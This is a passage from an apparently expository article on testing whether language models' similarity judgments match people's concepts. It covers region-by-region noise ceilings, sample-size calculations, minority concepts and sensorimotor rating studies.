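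Cloos and colleagues also started with random numbers and adjusted them to be as similar as possible to recordings from monkeys' brains, according to one score at a time. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of some dots. The artificial data could reach a CKA close to 1 while carrying less information than the real recordings about which of the two the monkey was attending to. In another dataset, the score at which the artificial data contained most of this information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure, so no single threshold for a "good" score would work for all measures.

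Giving every dimension equal weight would not solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues note that many of a network's dimensions are noise, which equal weighting would amplify along with the neglected features. Fitting the weights to human distances avoids this, but it can recover only the features that affect people's similarity judgments.

### Facts that similarity does not reflect

Most facts about a thing have little effect on what people find it similar to. A model may, as people do, place two painkillers close together because both relieve pain, yet not know a safe dose of either. A second model that knows both doses would place the drugs almost the same distance apart. The agreement score would therefore give no reason to prefer the second model for a medical task.

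In SPoSE, objects become similar only by sharing qualities, so knowledge of a quality that belongs to only one object can't affect any similarity. Examples are the dose of a particular drug and the year a particular bridge opened.

The score also doesn't change when a model lacks a fact that is true of every item. If all the items are drugs and the model doesn't represent that drugs can be dangerous in large amounts, the error applies to all of them and doesn't make any pair more or less similar.

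It takes far fewer dimensions to model people's similarity judgments than to describe what they know about the objects. The first THINGS embedding, which models similarity judgments, used 49 dimensions, and a typical object had values above zero on 14 of them. The larger of the two feature collections that Zheng and colleagues describe lists 5,929 properties for about a third as many objects, and even that omits much of what people know.

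Similarity still carries a good deal of information about the listed properties. Zheng and colleagues used their 49 dimensions to predict which objects had which properties. For the median property, an object with the property scored higher than an object without it about 90% of the time. Vectors computed from text did equally well. But many properties follow from an object's category. An embedding that groups birds together can predict that a robin has feathers, but this is little evidence that it could predict which birds migrate.

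An agreement score can be some evidence that a model knows the typical properties of familiar objects, but it is almost no evidence that the model knows their doses, dates, prices or operating instructions, which are the facts that matter for many practical tasks.

### Concepts that only some people hold

Averaging similarity structure over many people can also hide a gap in the model's knowledge. The average mostly reflects the concepts that most of them share, so a model can match it closely without having any of the concepts that only a minority holds.

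People's concepts vary even for common animals. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half judged animals and half politicians. Each person answered the same 36 questions twice, all about one animal or politician. Their two answers matched on 88% of questions, so most answers were not guesses.

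The researchers then grouped people whose answers followed the same pattern, using a statistical method that adds groups only when the data require them. With 100 people per concept, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. They estimate that the wider population holds at least ten to thirty versions of a common noun's meaning. Participants also overestimated how many others would agree with them.

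Marti and colleagues report that two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time, and as little as 33% for some concepts. Figures that low can't be plain rates of agreement, because on a question with two possible answers, two people from a large group agree at least about half the time even if opinion is evenly divided. The estimated number of versions of a concept doesn't depend on these figures, but it does depend on how consistent the researchers assume each person to be.

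Averaging hides minority versions of a concept. Suppose that 90% of people say a penguin is more like a chicken and 10% say it is more like a seal. If a study scores models against the majority answer, a model that always picks the chicken scores 100%. If it scores them against individual answers, that model matches 90% of them, which is the noise ceiling. A model that reproduced the disagreement, picking the seal 10% of the time, would match only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of individual answers, so it would score lower because it represented both groups.

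Correlations between matrices behave similarly. If the minority's distances are unrelated to the majority's but have the same spread, a model that exactly copies the majority's distances still has a correlation of 0.994 with the average of everyone's. Yet the minority may understand a concept best. For example, people with a severe peanut allergy probably know much more than the average crowd worker about which foods contain peanuts.

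Language models seem to express less variety than people. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested ten open models with 7 billion parameters each. They arranged the models in five pairs to isolate the effect of alignment training, which here means training a model on human or AI preferences between its answers. They simulated a population by making the models' answers more random or by putting different text before each question, such as a description of a person's age, home town and job.

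In one task, people and models chose the colour that goes best with each of 199 words. The researchers measured how much answers varied between individuals, relative to how much each individual's two answers to the same word varied. People scored 15.82, and every model scored well below that. Aligned models scored about 0.5 lower than their counterparts. This difference was statistically significant but small next to the human score, so alignment training probably explains only a little of the shortfall.

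The other task repeated Marti and colleagues' questions about animals and politicians. Among people, the estimated probability that a population holds more than one version of a concept was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Alignment training lowered the models' figure by about 0.08. According to the paper's abstract, no model reaches human-like diversity, but on this task a few models without alignment training did reach the human figure. The models generally did not show the extra disagreement about politicians that people showed.

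Adding random text to the prompt made the answers more varied than describing a person did. But Murthy and colleagues argue that much of the added variation was incoherent. Simulated individuals often disagreed with one another, yet their answers rarely fell into the consistent groups that people's answers did.

These models were small and, by 2026, old, but newer evidence points the same way. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared answers from 23 language models with answers from people in 13 languages. The models' answers were more alike than the human ones in every language and on every measure of similarity it used. However, it had only about 90 human answers per language, against about 34,500 from models, and what models write is only indirect evidence about their concepts.

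Giving a model information about a particular person may not help much either. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, each participant's associations with some images and asked it to predict that person's associations with other images. The predictions did not preserve the differences between individuals.

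A model that gives uniform answers may still represent concepts that those answers don't show. It could always pair the penguin with the chicken and still explain, if asked, why some people would choose the seal. A forced choice records only the model's top answer, so we can't tell from its high agreement with the average person or its lack of variety whether it has the minority's concept.

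## Testing for missing regions

A single score over a whole item set can hide a missing region, so a researcher has to score the model on each region separately, using enough questions from within that region. The researcher then has to repeat the comparison for particular kinds of property, such as how things taste or how people handle them. If a region still looks weak, direct questions can help show whether the model lacks the knowledge or the test failed to reveal it.

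### Scoring each region against its own ceiling

People agree more about some comparisons than others, so each region needs its own noise ceiling. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called Levels, with three kinds of odd-one-out question about pictures, and tested a range of image models on it.

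| Kind of triplet | Human ceiling | Image models |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures from broadly different categories | 61.9% | 36% to 57% |
| Pictures from the same category | 65.9% | 46% to 63% |
| Pictures that test the boundary between categories | 89.2% | 70% to 94% |

A model that agreed with people 62% of the time would match the ceiling on the first kind of triplet but fall 27 points below the ceiling on the third. The image classifier ViT-B did worst on the first kind, scoring 36%, barely better than guessing, although classifiers of its type did about as well as people at category boundaries. So a test should include triplets from inside regions as well as some that mix regions.

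After the researchers retrained the models on simulated human judgments, the models scored 66% to 69% on the first kind of triplet. These scores are above the human ceiling because they measure agreement with the majority's choice, while the ceiling measures agreement between individuals.

In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) scored models separately on six kinds of sentence: conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic and Gen Z slang. Each kind had 20 genuine examples and 20 altered ones, such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet". Students and models rated every sentence on 40 questions, such as whether it was sarcastic. The researchers ran RSA within each kind and estimated the ceiling by randomly splitting the students into two groups and comparing the groups' matrices.

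On the genuine sentences, GPT-4's correlations with the students ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85. They were highest for conventional and emotional sentences and lower for idioms and slang. Scoring each region separately also revealed changes that an average would have hidden. Gemma 4 31B reached 0.69 on slang, compared with 0.43 for the slightly smaller Gemma 3 27B, but across the Gemma series agreement on emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31. The researchers found no consistent benefit from model size.

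It is unclear how far GPT-4 fell short, because the paper gives two different ceilings. It reports human correlations of 0.95 to 1.00 for one round of the study and 0.75 to 0.85 for the other, although only the models' prompt changed between rounds. GPT-4 would reach the lower ceiling on its best kinds of sentence but miss the higher one on every kind.

Studdiford and colleagues broke down their results for 128 everyday objects by category. Models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food, which the researchers describe as an advantage for inanimate objects. The order of the categories, from best to worst match, was moderately consistent across models.

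However, the category sizes could produce the same order. The set has 7 containers and 10 pieces of furniture, against 20 animals and 31 foods, and a rotation in 30 dimensions can fit a few points almost perfectly. If the researchers refitted the rotation for each category, as their description suggests, even two random embeddings could get a Procrustes R² of about 0.9 on 7 items but only about 0.56 on 31, assuming all 30 dimensions are equally important. Each category's score needs its own shuffled baseline. The labels also need checking, since "honeypot" is listed as a container but defined as a South African shrub.

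Studdiford and colleagues also looked at individual items and found that models agreed with people more closely on concrete objects and typical members of a category, and less closely on words with several meanings. The weaker agreement on ambiguous words may come from the test itself, because people saw photographs while the models read only words. The photograph of a bow presumably showed a ribbon, as in the item's definition, but a model could take the word to mean a weapon. Giving models the definitions would remove this disadvantage.

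### How many triplets a region needs

Suppose a model with no gap would match individual people's answers on 67% of the triplets inside a region, close to the overall ceiling on THINGS, and a model with a gap would match 57%. The number of triplets needed to detect the difference is

*n* = [1.96 × √(*p*₀ × (1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₀ is 0.67 and *p*₁ is 0.57. The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. The result is about 180 triplets. A drop of only five points would take about 710.

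These numbers apply only if the 67% is known. If the researcher has to estimate it from a comparison region, each region needs about 370 triplets. Testing many regions also produces false alarms, about one for every twenty regions at the 5% level. With twenty regions, testing each at the 0.25% level keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. That raises the requirement from 180 to about 340 triplets per region, or 6,800 in total.

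Random sampling from the whole item set is a very inefficient way to get these triplets. The table shows how many would fall inside a region that contains about a tenth of the items.

| Triplets | Size of the region | Random triplets drawn | Expected inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample large enough for the test | 185 of 1,854 items | 184,000 | 180 |
| Human judgments in THINGS | 185 of 1,854 items | 4.7 million | 4,600 |
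| One model's answers in Studdiford and colleagues | 13 of 128 items | 35,000 | 29 |

The human data contain enough answers to score a model on a region of 185 items, but not enough repeated answers to estimate a ceiling for that region. A ceiling requires several people to answer the same triplets, and the region has about a million possible triplets, so hardly any would have more than one answer. The 29 answers from a typical model run are nearly useless for testing the region, because an agreement rate based on them would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

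Deliberately drawing triplets from inside the region solves this problem cheaply. If 20 people answer each of the 6,800 triplets, the 136,000 answers would cost about $1,900 at $15 an hour and the typical THINGS participant's speed.

The formula also assumes that the triplets are independent, but triplets that share an item are not. Suppose the results for two triplets that share an item correlate at 0.02, and let *q* be the share of pairs of triplets that have an item in common. Then *n* triplets are worth only

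*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × *q* × 0.02]

independent ones. To get the equivalent of 180, a researcher needs about 218 triplets if the region has 185 items to draw on and about 375 if it has 60. With 13 items, no number is enough, because even an unlimited supply of triplets would be worth only about 86 independent ones.

This limit applies to conclusions about the wider region that the items represent. Someone who cares only about those 13 foods can ask about all 286 of their triplets. To support a claim about food in general, adding foods will help more than asking more questions about the same ones.

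### Comparing one kind of property at a time

Collecting more ordinary triplets won't reveal that a model lacks one kind of property, such as how things feel or taste. The researcher has to test for that property directly, for instance by asking which two of three foods taste most alike.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, made the most thorough comparison of this kind, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It covered 4,442 English words, including abstract ones such as "justice". The human data came from two existing collections of ratings, with 829 and 3,500 participants. The researchers grouped the ratings into three domains:

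- Non-sensorimotor: pleasantness, dominance, emotional arousal, size, gender association, concreteness and ease of imagining.
- Sensory: touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight and sensations inside the body.
- Motor: actions with the foot or leg, the hand or arm, the mouth or throat, the torso and the head.

The researchers gave the same rating tasks to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. ChatGPT kept replying that it had no body when asked how much "you" experience a word through the senses, so they asked about "human beings" instead.

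They then ran RSA once for each of the three domains. In the sensory run, for example, each word was a list of six ratings, and the distance between two words was the distance between their lists. The researchers correlated each model's distance matrix with those of individual participants. The table gives the average correlation for each company's two models.

| Models | Non-sensorimotor | Sensory | Motor |
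|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Google | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

As effect sizes, measured in standard deviations across comparisons, agreement for the OpenAI models was only 0.13 lower in the sensory domain than in the non-sensorimotor domain, but 1.87 lower in the motor domain. For the Google models, agreement was 2.46 lower in the sensory domain and 2.24 lower in the motor domain. The title's claim therefore fits the Google models well, but the OpenAI models had a clear deficit only in the motor domain.

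The RSA compared models with people but not people with one another, so disagreement between participants could explain some of the low correlations. A separate analysis of single dimensions included a human baseline. In 16 of 28 non-sensorimotor comparisons, there was no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. The same was true of only 4 of 24 sensory comparisons and 2 of 20 motor comparisons, and all six involved GPT-4.

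Xu and colleagues also tested whether training on images helps. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images and text, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on text alone. They measured how closely each of the 18 dimensions was related to vision in people's ratings, then checked whether the image-trained models improved more on the visual ones. The strength of a dimension's link to vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% in Gemini's over PaLM 2. The improvement extended to related dimensions such as touch. But the newer models differed from the older ones in many other ways, so the study can't separate the effect of images from the effects of those differences.

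The four models date from 2023, and the sensory result no longer describes the best systems. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions. On the sensory dimensions, Gemini 3 Flash's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.89 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's at 0.84. These correlations make a large sensory gap unlikely, although they are not directly comparable with the RSA scores.

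The motor result was much weaker, but it rests on a single dimension, self-motion. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12 on it and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.39, both below the 0.49 of Gemma 3 4B, a far smaller model. Gemini 3.1 Pro is unlikely to contain less information about movement than Gemma 3 4B. The models may have interpreted "I relate this word to self-motion" differently, which the researchers could test by rewording the question.

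Another follow-up suggests that low scores on such ratings can come largely from how a model uses the scale. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with people on 1,572 words and found an RSA score of 0.19 for the sensory and motor ratings combined. Training the model on human ratings of 2,358 other words raised the score to 0.72, and training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's motor score also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

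The model could not have learned from a few thousand numbers what hundreds of unrelated words feel or sound like. It probably already had much of this information and learned to express it as a rating. Training on a question-and-answer version of the task helped much less, which fits this explanation. Before concluding that a model lacks information about a kind of property, a researcher could therefore give it some example ratings and test it on other words.

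Repeating the comparison with a second set of human ratings also helps. Gemini's ratings of emotional arousal correlated at 0.66 with the main set that Xu and colleagues used but at only 0.15 with another, so either figure alone would have been misleading.

### Asking the model directly

A model may contain information about a concept that it doesn't produce unprompted. Chlapanis and colleagues studied this with abstract words such as "justice", repeating two earlier experiments in which people listed whatever properties or situations came to mind. In the first experiment, each model gave four responses to each of 293 nouns, and this was repeated ten times. Another model sorted the responses into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social content, and verbal associations. The researchers then correlated how often models and people used each category across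 the nouns.

No model's average correlation exceeded 0.37, compared with a human ceiling of 0.97. In the second experiment, the models stayed below 0.37 and the ceiling was 0.91. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions and internal states than people did. Larger models did no better, and models resembled one another more than they resembled people. The automatic sorting doesn't explain the gap, because sorting the responses of three models by hand changed the average correlation by only about 0.01.

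The results for concrete words suggest that the gap is not specific to abstract concepts, although the researchers treat it that way. The models' correlations on concrete words ranged from 0.29 to 0.53, still far below a human ceiling of at least 0.92. Some of the gap could also come from comparing repeated runs of one model with a group of people, whose answers probably vary more.

The same models did much better when asked for ratings. The best model's correlation averaged 0.76 over the 14 dimensions. The paper gives the ceiling as 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another. The lower figure is more plausible, because the ceilings for single dimensions range from 0.62 to 0.91, and they could average 0.89 only if nearly all were at the top of that range. If 0.78 is right, the best model's ratings were close to the ceiling.

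Free listing shows what a model produces by default, which matters for some uses, such as a chatbot discussing grief. But a model that lists "court" and "law" for "justice" may still have learned that injustice makes people angry, so direct questions are better for finding out what it has learned.

The direct questions should cover what people in the relevant group know about the region's items. If the score on food is suspicious, the researcher might ask which foods spoil without refrigeration, which contain gluten, and what happens to an egg in boiling water. The researcher also needs a set of questions that people find equally hard about an unsuspicious region, such as furniture. Each set needs about 62 questions to detect, with 80% power, a drop from 90% correct on furniture to 70% on food.

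If the model answers both sets equally well, the low similarity score probably came from the prompt or from a different way of comparing foods. If it does much worse on food, even when the questions are reworded, the gap is probably real. Failing 62 questions doesn't show that everything about food is missing, so the researcher should report which kinds of questions the model got wrong.

### Where the list of regions comes from

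Testing region by region requires a list of regions, which brings back the inventory problem on a coarser scale. A model that fails on food fails one region in ten if the list treats food as a single region, but three in twelve if the list splits it into ingredients, dishes and drinks.

The coarser problem is easier in one respect, because researchers can show that a model has a gap in its knowledge of food by testing only that region. They need a complete list of regions only to claim that the model has no gaps. A single item set can supply a usable list for finding particular gaps, but a list drawn from THINGS will not include professions or family relationships.

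One way to avoid naming regions is to compare close neighbours wherever they occur. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, developed a version of RSA that ranks all the distances as usual but then counts only pairs that are near neighbours in at least one of the two systems. In a simulation with 20 points in five classes, they kept the class centres fixed and shuffled the points within each class. Ordinary RSA gave 0.93, while the near-neighbour version gave −0.16. When they instead moved the classes but kept the arrangement within each class, ordinary RSA gave 0.14 and the near-neighbour version gave 1.00.

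The researchers used the method to compare 16 language models with one another on ordinary sentences from the web. The average correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs, but about 0.10 when they counted only each sentence's nearest neighbours, up to 0.5% of the set. The models therefore agreed much more on the broad layout than on the details. Nobody seems to have used the method to compare people with models yet, but it requires only two distance matrices.

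Some of the drop may come from how the method selects pairs. If a selected pair is far apart in one system, it must be close in the other, which pulls the correlation down even when the two systems are unrelated. This may explain why the shuffled classes scored −0.16 rather than zero. In a comparison with people, a researcher could avoid the problem by selecting the pairs that people consider close.

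Wu and Khosla also defined neighbourhoods by content, and most of the drop disappeared. The correlation was 0.48 across a varied set of sentences, 0.50 within groups of sentences with the same meaning, and 0.46 within groups about the same situation. It was much lower only within groups with the same grammatical form, at 0.33. A weak local score therefore doesn't imply a weak score on any region that a person would recognise, and the researcher still has to check which items are responsible.

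To test for missing regions, a researcher can compute how often the model matches people on triplets containing each item, then check whether the items with the lowest agreement lie close together in the human embedding. If those items are zucchini, leek and bok choy, the model may be missing the region for vegetables. If they are bow, fly and tank, the more likely cause is that each word has several meanings.

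Some items will have low agreement rates by chance. With 5,000 random triplets over 128 items, each item appears in about 117, so its agreement rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Even if the model were equally good on every item, the worst of the 128 would typically fall about 11 points below the average. The test is meant to detect a drop of 10 points, so the researcher has to confirm any suspicious cluster with new triplets.

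Choosing triplets adaptively makes the search more efficient. In 2011, Omer Tamuz and co-workers published a method that uses the answers so far to pick the next triplet expected to reveal most about the embedding. Studdiford and colleagues fitted their models' embeddings with an algorithm from that work but drew their triplets at random. A search for gaps could instead favour triplets on which people and the model are likely to disagree. After 5,000 random triplets, for example, the next 1,000 could all involve the ten items on which the model did worst and their closest neighbours. Those triplets would over-represent the model's weak points, so they should not count towards its overall score.

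Clustering and adaptive sampling can find gaps only among the items already in the set. To find gaps outside it, researchers can ask people to nominate topics. They might ask nurses, farmers, mechanics and parents what they know well that an outsider would get wrong, then have them list about 60 items for each topic.

The nominations also give a rough estimate of how incomplete the list is. By a standard result in statistics, the chance that the next nomination will be new is about the number of topics named exactly once divided by the total number of nominations. If 80 topics are named exactly once in 1,000 nominations, the next nomination has about an 8% chance of being new.

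This estimate depends on whether nominations such as "baking" and "making bread" are counted as the same topic. It also covers only topics that the people asked would think to mention. They are likely to leave out what seems too obvious to count as knowledge, such as how to step aside for a stranger in a corridor.
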